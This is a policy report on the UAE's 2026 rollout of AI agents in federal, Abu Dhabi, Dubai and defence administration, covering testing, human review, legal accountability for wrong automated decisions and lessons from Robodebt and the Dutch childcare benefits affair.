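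### The Microsoft agreement

In July 2026 Abu Dhabi announced that it had given Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to 26,000 civil servants in 27 entities, adding to 9,000 existing licences for a total of 35,000. Copilot mainly drafts and summarises, which is the lowest degree of autonomy, and having a licence means only that an employee can use it. The department could easily publish how many of the 35,000 licence holders use Copilot each week.

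The same announcement included a target, with no separate deadline, of more than 1,000 agents across the emirate's public sector. They would do work such as processing documents, answering queries and analysing policy. According to the Department of Government Enablement, Abu Dhabi had also agreed in February to use AI from Inception, another G42 company, in purchasing and personnel.

### Rules that software can read

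On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi and OpenAI launched the Machine-Readable Government initiative. It converts selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use to check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each result to the rule behind it and remain responsible for the final decision, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The first pilot, with the emirate's food safety authority, already checks food imports.

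The announcements do not include a converted rule, so the example here is invented. Suppose clause 14 of a food regulation allows a company to import chilled poultry with "a valid health certificate and adequate remaining shelf life", and lets the authority accept other evidence of safety "in exceptional cases". Converting and using the clause could work like this:

1. A lawyer splits the clause into its parts: the product, the certificate, the shelf life and the exception.
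2. The lawyer and a programmer decide which facts settle each part. For the certificate, these are the issuer, the expiry date and the date the shipment arrives.
3. They turn each part into a test with a yes or no answer. "Valid" becomes "the issuer is on the approved list and the certificate has not expired on arrival". "Adequate" needs a number, so they choose at least half of the total shelf life.
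4. They label each test with the clause number and the date the clause took effect, and send any shipment that fails to an official.
5. When a shipment arrives, an AI model reads its documents and fills in the facts, and ordinary software runs the tests.
6. An official sees that the chicken has 9 of its 20 days left and fails the shelf-life test under clause 14, and then decides.

Abu Dhabi's system may give the AI model a larger role, such as converting the rules or judging each shipment directly, which could make the results less consistent.

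Much of the clause's meaning can be lost in the third step. The word "adequate" may have been chosen to let inspectors use their judgement. An inspector might accept chicken with 45 per cent of its shelf life left if a supermarket will sell it within two days, and refuse chicken with 60 per cent left if the lorry's refrigeration failed. Software with a 50 per cent threshold gets both cases wrong. Whoever picked that number has in effect made law, so the authority should approve and publish it as it would a regulation.

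The exception is even easier for a programmer to leave out, because no simple test can recognise an exceptional case. Without it, the software is stricter than the law. Sending cases that fail the test to an official helps only if the official remembers that exceptions exist, so the screen should show the whole clause beside the failed test.

A rule's meaning also depends on court rulings, definitions in other laws and later amendments. A link to clause 14 shows where a test came from, but it does not prove that the test is a correct reading of the clause. The authority could check this by having two teams convert the same clauses separately and running both versions on 1,000 old shipments. Wherever the results differed, either a team made a mistake or the clause was ambiguous.

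Beyond individual applications, converted rules can help officials find conflicts between departments' rules and test a change before making it, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). For example, the food authority could raise the shelf-life threshold to 60 per cent in a copy of the system and count how many of last year's shipments would have failed. Such testing may be the best use of the technology, because no importer loses a shipment if the software is wrong.

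CairoScene also reports that Abu Dhabi does not intend the system to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas or in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This limit is sensible, but the planned uses include construction permits and freelance licences, and people need a freelance licence to work for themselves. The government will have to specify which of those cases count as routine.

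There is little evidence so far. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reported that the partnership began early in the year and would cut processing from days to minutes. However, Abu Dhabi has not published times from the food pilot. CairoScene mentions active uses in 40 entities, but this probably refers to AI in general, because Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) concluded that "what exists today is a single pilot".

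On the same day, OpenAI and Inception42 signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's models through government, businesses and education across the UAE. Federal entities could therefore end up with the same models as Abu Dhabi.

### Dubai's accelerator and its 93 agents

On 5 October 2026 the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, launched an accelerator for AI agents in public-facing services. The accelerator will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Al Bayan describes it as part of Dubai Future Accelerators, an older programme in which companies and government bodies work on problems together.

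Dubai does not appear to have published any results by early December, which is unsurprising after two months. A good early sign would be a list of the uses the accelerator rejected, with reasons. If it approves nearly everything, it is probably promoting agents more than assessing them.

On 18 November, Dubai's Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan, launched 93 AI agents for personnel, finance and purchasing. They work inside a system that 85 government entities share. Dubai expects them to carry out over 34 million tasks a year, save 812,000 working hours and cut costs by Dh151 million, according to Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*.

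These forecasts imply a saving of about 86 seconds per task, so most of the tasks must be small, such as matching an invoice to an order. The hours saved are equivalent to about 450 full-time jobs. The cost saving works out at Dh186 per hour, which suggests it is mostly the value of staff time. Saseendran's report does not mention any plan to cut jobs or hire fewer people.

Sheikh Hamdan also approved the City AI Agent, a single assistant meant to coordinate requests across Dubai's government. It sounds similar to Mira, which the federal government unveiled five days later, but it has no announced launch date.

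### How the three programmes compare

| | Federal government | Abu Dhabi | Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 per cent of services and operations | "AI-native" government, every process automated, over 1,000 agents | Assess hundreds of uses in 33 entities, build the City AI Agent |
| Deadline | Probably April 2028 | 2027 | None announced |
| Budget | Not published | Dh13 billion for all digital services | Not published |
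| Main suppliers | 17 FedAI partners, six of them named | Microsoft, OpenAI and G42 companies | Not named in the announcements |
| Published evidence | Launches and plans, but no share of work converted | 35,000 Copilot licences, over 100 uses of AI, one pilot with converted rules | Forecasts for 93 agents |

Of the three governments, Abu Dhabi has published the most and is the only one with a public budget. None of the three has published error rates for its agents. Abu Dhabi's deadline comes first, so how it reports on 2027 may give an early idea of how strictly the federal government will judge itself a few months later.

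### Whether emirate services could count towards the 50 per cent

Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's own programmes should not count towards the target, because it covers only federal entities. But officials often describe the target as half of "government", so an imprecise final report could include the emirates without anyone announcing that the scope had changed.

Counting emirate transactions towards the federal target could greatly increase the reported share. Suppose federal entities handle 300 million transactions in a year and agents take part in 100 million of them, or 33 per cent. If the government added 200 million emirate transactions, 160 million of them with agents, the combined share would be 52 per cent. The federal ministries would appear to have met the 50 per cent target without moving any more of their own services to agents.

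Services that both levels of government provide are a harder case. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app, renews national identity cards. A federal authority issues the cards. If the app collects the documents and pays the fee, Abu Dhabi could report the renewal as its own work while the federal authority counts it towards the 50 per cent.

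A fair rule would credit a federal entity only when its own agent did part of the work the entity is legally responsible for. The federal authority could count a card if its agent checked the application, but not if the authority only printed the card after TAMM's software had done everything else.

### When two agents handle the same request

None of the announcements explains how a federal agent and an emirate agent would together handle a request that involves both governments. For example, if the restaurant owner moves to a new address and asks Dubai's City AI Agent to update everything, Dubai has to change her trade licence and the federal labour ministry has to change her company's record.

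The agents could easily leave the job half done, whereas two officials would probably sort out a problem by phone. Dubai's agent might change the licence and take the fee, and the ministry's agent might then reject the new address because its copy of the licence is a day old. Or each agent might wait for the other to finish, and the owner would see "in progress" for weeks.

Software engineers have a standard solution to the first problem. Each agent reports once it has checked that it can complete its part, and neither changes a record until both have reported. If the agents have not finished within, say, a day, the request should go to a named official. Both governments should also record the request under the same case number, so that an auditor investigating a failure does not have to match federal and Dubai logs by name and time.

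The agents may also work under different legal limits. The decree-law that the government announced on 8 December regulates AI in federal entities, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026). The National reported that the decree-law does not allow AI systems to take over the decision-making powers of government authorities. If Dubai let its agent change the licence alone but an official had to review the ministry's part, the owner would still have to wait for the official.

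The federal AI and Data Authority is the obvious body to draft common rules for such requests, but Abu Dhabi and Dubai would each have to agree to them.

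## AI in the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence is part of the federal government, so the 50 per cent target should apply to at least some of its work. But the ministry has disclosed very little about how it uses AI. Its main announcement describes a package of projects in general terms, and most of the other details come from the US military or a software vendor.

### What the ministry has announced

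By late April 2026 the ministry was preparing to introduce an "integrated package" of AI and digital projects, Gulf News reported. It wants to use AI to help with planning and data analysis, and other new systems to manage resources more efficiently. It also hopes to respond faster to security threats, upgrade its digital infrastructure and use AI across defence operations. Gulf News did not name any of the systems or the "strategic partners" involved, or give a budget or deadline.

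The ministry linked the projects to the UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031, and the report does not mention agents or the 50 per cent target. The ministry may therefore have planned the projects before the prime minister announced the Agentic AI Project. Some of the work could be ordinary digitisation, such as replacing paper records of spare parts with a database.

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, is the minister of defence and chairs the Defence Council. In February the council discussed adopting new technologies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs first Defence Council meeting of 2026* (2026). In June it reviewed programmes to develop the defence system and improve readiness, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs second Defence Council Meeting of 2026* (2026).

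Mohamed bin Mubarak Al Mazrouei serves under him as Minister of State for Defence Affairs. He was undersecretary of the Abu Dhabi Crown Prince's Court for 13 years, according to UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Mohamed bin Mubarak Fadhel Al Mazrouei*. The ministry also has an assistant minister for digital transformation, technology and AI, whose office oversees the package. Because the office is permanent, it suggests that the ministry plans further work beyond a single announcement.

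Sheikh Hamdan also oversees the partner programme for FedAI, the shared civil platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). His two roles don't show that the Ministry of Defence uses FedAI, and a ministry with classified data has good reasons to keep its systems separate.

*UAE 2026* (2026), a round-up of the country's achievements in AI from the armed forces' magazine, Al Jundi, repeats the 50 per cent target. It covers projects including drones that monitor houbara birds and a metal-sorting machine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but names no AI system at the Ministry of Defence. The ministry may have such systems and keep them secret.

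There is just as little on record about training. On 11 February, two months before the project began, Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, gave one lecture on national AI policy to officers and officials at the National Defence College (2026). The federal plan to train 80,000 employees almost certainly excludes the armed forces, because outside estimates put them at more than 60,000 active members and the 80,000 must also include the federal government's teachers, nurses and office staff. The plan may cover the ministry's civilian employees.

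### The task force with the United States

The military AI project described most clearly in public is Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint unit with the US. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, announced it on 28 July. About 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity will work in Abu Dhabi on AI to support intelligence work, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security.

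It is unclear whether the Ministry of Defence runs the Emirati side. CENTCOM's commander discussed the idea with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, in 2025. The commander also met the chief of staff of the UAE's armed forces that September, according to *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, an analysis by AGSI, a research institute in Washington.

Accounts also conflict on when the two countries finalised the agreement to create the unit. AGSI writes that they did so in June and launched the task force in late August. But DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that a CENTCOM spokesman said on 28 July that they still had to sign a memorandum of understanding. They may have settled the terms in June and signed later.

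A former senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that the announcement was "unusually broad" and might be mainly for show. The official wanted to know what classified information the two sides could share, who would approve it and on which networks they would work. These doubts are reasonable, because a team of 20 could adapt a few tools for Emirati use but could do little more unless both militaries gave it data.

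The US and Emirati militaries already work closely together. DefenseScoop reports that in the war with Iran, Emirati forces have intercepted thousands of Iranian projectiles, supplied intelligence and taken part in joint strikes. According to AGSI, in mid-July the US eased the UAE's access to advanced AI chips and servers by treating it as a Major Defense Partner under US export rules. The public record does not show how many of those chips, if any, will go to the ministry.

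CENTCOM's announcement does not specify what "intelligence support" involves. AGSI reports that CENTCOM already uses AI tools in the war to combine different sources of intelligence and speed up targeting. The task force might work on similar tools, or on something harmless, such as translating documents.

### Which defence work the target covers

The framework that the Cabinet adopted in May sets out the role of "each ministry and federal entity", according to Dubai Media Office. Read literally, that phrase includes the Ministry of Defence. The ministry also says on its web page *Minister of State for Defense* that it wants to support federal efforts to improve government performance.

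In the Agentic AI Project, "operations" means internal office work. The list of areas from the June workshop includes personnel, purchasing and maintenance, but no military activity. The table below applies that meaning to the ministry. Its last column is an inference, since the government has not explained how it will treat defence.

| Work | What an agent might do | Does the target plausibly cover it? |
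|---|---|---|
| Personnel and pay | Process a leave request | Yes |
| Purchasing | Match an invoice for uniforms to an order | Yes |
| Maintenance | Order a part for a lorry | Yes, at least for buildings and ordinary vehicles |
| National service records | Prepare a student's request to postpone service | Yes, and it could count as a public service |
| Intelligence analysis | Search satellite images for missile launchers | Probably not |
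| Command support | Recommend where to send a patrol ship | Probably not |
| Uncrewed systems | Steer a drone around bad weather | Probably not |

National service is compulsory for Emirati men, so those records affect thousands of families. Requests to postpone service resemble applications to civil ministries. A student submits proof of a university place, and an official checks it against written rules.

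The ministry's published aims are too broad to class as either administrative or operational. "Resource management" could mean counting tyres in a warehouse or deciding which squadron gets a spare engine during a war. "Data analysis" could cover fuel bills or radar signals. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the package is administrative until the ministry names its systems.

Secrecy could also distort the national figure. Suppose the civil ministries have 1,000 services and operations and have converted 450 of them, or 45 per cent. The Ministry of Defence then reports converting 180 of its 200 but keeps the list secret. The national figure rises to 52.5 per cent, and the government meets its target because of 180 conversions that outsiders cannot check. Publishing the figure with and without defence would solve this without revealing secrets.

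### Why the tests for a permit agent do not carry over

A civil ministry can test an agent on thousands of old permit applications, release it gradually and withdraw it if it makes too many mistakes. The Ministry of Defence could do much the same with an agent that checks invoices, but these methods provide much less evidence of how well an agent would perform in military operations.

The biggest difference from civilian work is that an enemy wants the software to fail. Suppose a system finds 98 per cent of the missile launchers in a set of old satellite images. If the enemy learns what the system looks for, it can hide the real launchers under netting and put wooden decoys elsewhere. The system might then find only 40 per cent, although nobody has changed the software. Some permit applicants cheat too, but most do not, so last year's applications are a fair guide to next year's.

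The ministry could have its own specialists play the enemy and try to fool the system for as long as it is in use. This would find many weaknesses, but it could not produce a reliable error rate, because Iran might think of a trick that the specialists missed.

An enemy can also attack the computers. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop called Iranian cyberattacks on the task force's networks "inevitable", and Iran has already struck critical infrastructure and US data-processing facilities in the UAE. Any test should therefore include switching the system off without warning, to see whether officers can still do the job.

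Many military decisions also have few precedents. If the ministry has records of only 20 crises in which a neighbour moved its navy, and the software judges all 20 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, or higher if the next crisis is unlike the earlier ones. Air defence is an exception because the UAE has data on thousands of interceptions from the war, though the data will become less useful when Iran changes its weapons.

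Releasing the software gradually works for permits because a ministry can correct most of the early mistakes, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Running the software in parallel with officers is safer and probably the best test available, but it leaves some of the software's judgments unchecked. If the software marks a building as a weapons store and the officers decide not to strike it, they may never find out what was inside.

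Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the ministry to check the results. If the ministry published, for example, that its system misses twice as many drones in a sandstorm as in clear weather, an enemy would learn when to attack. People harmed by a mistake may never learn that software played a part, so the ministry cannot rely on complaints to reveal errors.

Independent testing would still be possible. The government could give a security-cleared team from outside the ministry and its suppliers the power to test a system and block its use. It could then name the team and the types of system it had examined, while keeping the results secret.

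### Domestic suppliers

EDGE, the state-owned defence group, is an established weapons supplier to the armed forces, but its AI work for the ministry is harder to document. The EDGE executive Chaouki Kasmi said in *How artificial intelligence is radically changing defence technology development* (Ibrahim, 2025) that the UAE was positioning itself as a developer and provider of technology instead of merely a consumer. His statement describes a national strategy and does not show which AI systems the ministry has bought.

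A newer company, defenseAI, has published more about its products. It launched publicly in Abu Dhabi on 23 November 2026 after three years in secret, and has more than 100 engineers, according to Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite*. Its main product is a command system that combines information from different forces. Its three other products show commanders what is happening, help them plan, and track whether forces and equipment are ready.

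The company's founder, Hisham Fadel, said that some of its systems were "already in the field", without naming the force that uses them. Five days after the launch, the company was still in talks with defence bodies about their requirements and integration, according to الموقف العربي's *defenseAI الإماراتية تشغّل أنظمتها الدفاعية الأولى* (2026). Both could be true if one unit is trying the software while the company negotiates a larger contract, or if the first customer is abroad. There is no good evidence yet that the ministry has bought the software.

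Foreign companies also want this business. Before the April announcement, the ministry's director of capability development, Brigadier General Khamis Al Kaabi, joined a panel on command networks at a defence AI conference, according to Al Jundi. The Middle East head of the US arms company Lockheed Martin was among the other speakers, and another Lockheed Martin employee moderated. Al Kaabi's participation shows that the ministry is interested in AI for command, but not that it has chosen a supplier.

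### Human control over the use of force

Emirati officials have said more about why the armed forces need AI than about its limits. Warner reports in *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI* that Al Olama told a defence conference of a pressing need to bring AI into defence despite the challenges. The air force commander, Major General Rashid Al Shamsi, has described a battlespace dominated by "hypersonic weapons, autonomous drones, and AI-enabled systems", according to Dubai Protocol.

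At the conference that Al Jundi covered, one speaker promised that the country's use of AI in defence would continue to "reflect our values and our humanity as a nation". This principle is decent but too general for an officer to use when deciding whether a drone may fire without approval.

The UAE's position at the United Nations is not much clearer. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the risks and asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views. It passed by 164 votes to 5. The UAE abstained, as did seven other countries, including China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Abstaining did not commit the UAE to allowing or banning such weapons. The General Assembly has voted on the subject again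 since then, so the 2023 vote may not reflect the UAE's current position.

Among the suppliers, Fadel promised that defenseAI would "keep judgement and authority firmly with the people accountable for the outcome". How much control people would keep depends on what "authority" means. If an explosive drone boat is two kilometres from a port and approaching at 40 knots, an officer has a little over a minute and a half to assess the evidence and decide whether to fire. Under one policy, the officer must approve every shot. Under another, the officer authorises the defence of the port at sunset, and the software chooses targets until morning. Officials could describe both as human control, but under the second policy no person would check whether a target was a drone boat or a fishing boat before the software fired.

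## Who answers when an agent makes a wrong decision

Human control also matters in decisions far less dramatic than firing on a boat. Suppose an accountant in Sharjah applies through her employer to renew her residence permit, and an AI agent at ICP, the federal immigration authority, refuses because her file contains a report that she left an employer without notice. The report is about another woman with the same name and date of birth, and a clerk attached it to the accountant's file two years ago.

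The case is invented, but immigration records sometimes fail to match people. The authorities give each person a Unified Identification Number, but some people end up with several, and Emirates 24|7 has a guide to merging them. The accountant has the opposite problem, since her file describes two people.

### Who made the decision in law

The decree-law that the government announced on 8 December 2026 makes it fairly clear that the federal entity is responsible. Federal entities may use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without the government first amending each existing law. But using AI does not transfer or delegate an entity's powers, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*. In law, therefore, ICP refused the accountant. She does not have to work out whether the AI model, the company that built the agent or the clerk was at fault,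 and ICP should not be able to defend itself by blaming the software.

Responsibility is less clear when the mistake began at another entity. The labour ministry handles reports of missing employees, so ICP could tell the accountant to take it up with the ministry, and the ministry could reply that it never refused her anything. *Human-centric AI*, a mostly favourable article in The Week, lists this among the risks of agents that act across several systems. The sensible rule would be for the entity that made the decision to answer to the accountant and sort out the record with the other entity itself.

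The decree-law also bars AI from exercising discretion in an entity's place, although AI may analyse a case and recommend a result. A power is discretionary when the law lets an official choose between outcomes. If the rules require ICP to refuse anyone with an open absence report, the agent could probably issue the refusal itself, because there is no choice to make. If ICP may renew the permit despite the report, an official has to decide. An official might therefore review the accountant's case only if the regulation gives ICP that choice.

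The law's scope has a large gap. Al Bayan reports that it excludes AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and that cannot set its own course or act through other systems. This scope resembles the strict definition of an agent, but it leaves out many systems with the lowest degree of autonomy. If a tool only recommends refusing the accountant and a tired official clicks "accept", she still loses her permit, but ICP may have no duty under this law to assess the tool's risks or to tell her that AI played a part.

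At least some of the first four federal agents probably fall outside the law for this reason, even if ministries count them towards the 50 per cent target.

### What the accountant can find out

When AI plays a substantial part in preparing a decision that has legal effects for a particular person, the entity must tell that person. ICP should therefore tell the accountant that an agent took part in the decision to refuse her. That would not help her much unless she also learned the reason, which was a report from a company she has never worked for. None of the published accounts of the decree-law mentions a duty to give reasons, and UAE administrative law generally requires them only when a particular statute does.

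Confidentiality, security and information protection also limit the duty to disclose. Those limits could matter a lot for residence permits, because every renewal includes a security check. ICP has good grounds to hide the details of a terrorism investigation, but an absence report is hardly secret. The Cabinet still has to issue general rules under the law (Khitam Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). It could use them to require that entities withhold only the sensitive part of a reason.

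The agent's log would be the best evidence. The control tower may hold it, but no published rule gives a resident the right to see the part about her own case. If the refusal listed the records it was based on, the accountant would spot in seconds the unfamiliar employer that an official might never notice.

Other government documents on AI give her principles to cite but little she could enforce. The UAE's non-binding AI charter of 2024 sets out twelve principles, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. According to Al Bayan, the August design guide, which lets users object to a result, also tells entities to explain the steps and keep users informed of what the agent has done. But a judge is unlikely to annul a refusal because the agent ignored a design guide. The project's National Committee also issued operating rules in August, which Aletihad describes as a common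 framework for carrying out the project and reaching its targets faster. These rules seem to be about managing the project and to have little bearing on complaints.

### Who can reverse the refusal

An ICP official could fix the accountant's file in a few minutes. The hard part is reaching one with the authority to do it, and she has roughly three routes:

1. She or her employer complains through ICP's ordinary customer service channels.
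2. She lodges a formal grievance, which asks ICP to reconsider the decision.
3. She asks a federal court to annul the refusal.

Under the decree-law, the use of AI must not weaken existing rights to lodge a grievance, object, appeal or ask for a review. The decree-law protects rights that other laws already provide, so it probably does not give the accountant a new one.

Under the constitution, federal courts hear disputes between individuals and the federal government. A person usually has 60 days after learning of an administrative decision to ask a court to annul it, and filing a formal grievance interrupts that period. A judge can annul a decision if, for example, the entity broke the law or misused its power. Refusing one woman because of another's record should be an easy case. The main legal risk is that the government might argue that deciding which foreigners may stay is an "act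 of sovereignty", which UAE courts do not review.

Delay is probably the bigger danger. The holder of an expired residence permit usually has a grace period of one to six months, and then owes a fine of Dh50 a day. If the accountant's grace period is 60 days and ICP takes 60 days to answer her grievance, she will get to court just as the fines begin. By then, her employer may have hired somebody else. The most useful safeguard would be a rule that a refusal has no effect on a person's status while a complaint is open, but the published accounts of the decree-law do not mention one.

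### Who pays

UAE civil law generally requires whoever causes harm to compensate for it, and people can bring such claims against government entities. The accountant would have to prove that ICP was at fault, that she lost money, and that the fault caused the loss. If she went two months without her monthly salary of Dh9,000 and paid Dh3,000 in fines, she would have lost Dh21,000. A lawyer might charge Dh15,000 to recover it, and UAE courts usually award the winner only a small part of such fees, so she might reasonably give up the claim.

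None of the accounts of the decree-law mentions compensation. ICP could cancel the fines and pay a fixed amount for each week of a wrongful refusal, without waiting for anyone to sue. This would give it a financial reason to find its mistakes early. ICP might then recover the money from the agent's supplier, if their contract allows it, but the accountant should not have to wait while they argue.

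Participants in a closed-door discussion held by the think tank ORF Middle East wanted liability rules, independent certification and named officials in charge of highly autonomous systems before any large rollout of government agents. The UAE has done part of this through the decree-law, which makes the entity responsible. The law came after the first four agents but three months before Mira opens to the public. It is unclear whether ICP has to name an official in charge of the renewal agent.

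### The personal data law

The UAE's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) seems at first to be what the accountant needs. Article 18 lets people object to automated decisions that have legal consequences for them or seriously affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has already consented to the processing, but people can still ask for a human to review the decision. The law also lets people have incorrect data about them corrected.

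But Article 2 excludes government data, government authorities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The accountant could use Article 18 if a private recruitment agency's software rejected her for a job, but she cannot use it against ICP. A contractor running ICP's agent would probably be exempt too, because it would be working with government data.

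Even private companies do not yet know exactly what the PDPL requires of them. The implementing regulations, which should settle matters such as people's rights and the reporting of data breaches, were due by about March 2022. They had still not been issued on 15 June 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The accounts of the December decree-law do not mention them, so they were probably still unissued nearly six months later.

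Morgan Lewis adds that no authority had a clear mandate to supervise the private sector under the PDPL, and that the UAE Data Office never became fully operational. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which absorbed that office, could issue the regulations, but those regulations would not help the accountant unless the government also removed its own exemption.

The December decree-law partly fills the gap. Entities may give an AI system data only for an authorised purpose, and must take measures against unauthorised access, use, disclosure and changes. But these duties fall on the entity, and it is unclear whether she can do anything if ICP breaches them.

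An auditor could find the problem without waiting for her to complain. The UAE Accountability Authority audits federal entities and reports to the president, which gives it some independence from the ministers it examines. It has traditionally focused on public money and corruption, and would need staff who can test AI systems. The AI and Data Authority has more technical knowledge, but it also promotes the technology it would audit.

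### "Human leads, AI enables"

Officials have described the role of people differently over the year. In January, before the Agentic AI Project existed, Maryam Al Hammadi said of AI in law-making that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet. In April the prime minister spoke of AI that acts "without human intervention", according to the Dubai Media Office. By August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", which ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* attributes to Huda Al Hashimi. A few weeks later the UAE Government portal again described systems that "make decisions".

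These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an entity can be responsible for something that none of its staff has seen. A bakery is responsible for the bread its machines make overnight, and ICP can likewise be responsible for 10,000 refusals that no official has read. The decree-law appears to accept this for decisions that involve no discretion. If so, the April plan is lawful for a straightforward renewal but unlawful where an official has a choice to make.

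The decree-law says AI-generated decisions "need human review", according to The National's summary, but an official may not have to read every case. Al Bayan's fuller account says review must be in proportion to the type of use, its risk and the system's autonomy, and can take different forms under the Cabinet's future rules. Another law can still ban automated decisions in a particular area. How closely officials check decisions like the accountant's will depend largely on which forms of review the Cabinet allows for them.

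### Three forms of human review

An official can approve each case before the decision takes effect, check a sample afterwards, or look only at cases where somebody appeals.

How safe it is to have an official approve each case depends on how many cases the official has. Somebody who approves 400 renewals in an eight-hour day, without a break, has 72 seconds for each, which is long enough to notice an expired passport. To discover the accountant's problem, the official would have to open the absence report, find the passport number and compare it with hers, which might take five minutes. At that rate, the official would finish 96 cases a day, and ICP would need more than four people to do the work of one.

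ICP could avoid most of that cost by giving officials more time to review each proposed refusal. If the agent proposes to refuse 20 of the 400 applicants, the official can spend five minutes on each of those and still have a minute for each of the other 380.

Even an official with plenty of time might approve a refusal if the screen shows "absence report on file, recommend refusal", because the file does contain the report. The screen has to show the original report beside the application. Officials may also stop closely checking the recommendations of software that is usually right, as the experiments on over-reliance suggest.

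Sampling is much cheaper but rarely helps a particular person. If ICP checks 2 per cent of refusals, the accountant has a 1 in 50 chance of being in the sample. Sampling can also miss a pattern. Suppose the agent refuses 10,000 people and confuses 100 of them with someone else. A sample of 200 refusals would contain about two of those errors, and a busy manager could easily dismiss both as clerical.

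Review on appeal concentrates officials' time on people who say something is wrong. It fails those who don't know why ICP refused them, can't write a complaint or are afraid to. If 500 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong and one in five of the people wrongly refused complains, appeals can fix at most 100 of them. The manager would then see no more than 100 successful complaints among a million renewals and might conclude the agent is excellent.

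For residence permits, it would probably be best for an official to check every refusal before it takes effect and a random sample of approvals. If ICP handles a million renewals a year and refuses 1 per cent, spending ten minutes on each refusal would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job, which is a small cost for the harm it would prevent. The experts at the ORF Middle East discussion also wanted human decision-making to remain central in immigration, but accepted more automation for services such as parking.

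In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, the analyst Manish Ranjan recommends sorting decisions in advance into those that software can make alone, those that need review and those that people must lead. He also warns that agents could be biased when serving a population with so many languages and cultures, and wants audits to continue after launch. Those audits could start with names. The same Arabic or Urdu name can have several English spellings, so an agent that matches records by name may confuse people from some countries much more often than others.

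Any of these checks can disappear when budgets shrink. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The UAE also expects agents to lower its operating costs, which include paying reviewers.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two of the best-documented failures of automated administration happened in rich democracies with experienced civil services. Neither involved an AI agent.

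From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and flag her as overpaid. People flagged this way had to prove that the software was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

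Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its peak, the new system sent about that many notices a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

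Appeals did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them, so officials kept using the same method on everyone else.

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly before 2019. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, might have to repay a whole year of childcare benefit. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

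Software played a smaller part there, but its role was closer to what the UAE plans. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and that the officials knew a score was high but were given no explanation why. The highest administrative court offered little remedy, since it upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019.

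The table compares safeguards that were missing or weak in these cases with the UAE's position in December 2026.

| Safeguard | Australia | Netherlands | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of legality and risk before launch | Officials went ahead despite legal warnings | Failed to prevent discrimination | Required for AI that the decree-law covers |
| Reviewers can see why software flagged a person | Little review of individual cases | No | No public rule |
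| The government has to prove its claim | Not in practice | Not in practice | No public rule for agents |
| A successful appeal leads to a review of similar cases | No | No | No public rule |
| Outsiders can investigate and publish | Yes, but it took years | Yes, but it took years | Very limited |

The UAE is ahead on the first safeguard, on paper, because the decree-law requires entities to assess and classify risks before and during use. But it might not have covered either scandal. The Dutch model only produced a score, which seems to be the kind of analysis the decree-law excludes. Robodebt followed fixed rules, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether such software counts as AI. A government can harm hundreds of thousands of people without advanced AI, so it would be safer to apply the duties to any software that substantially affects a decision about a person.

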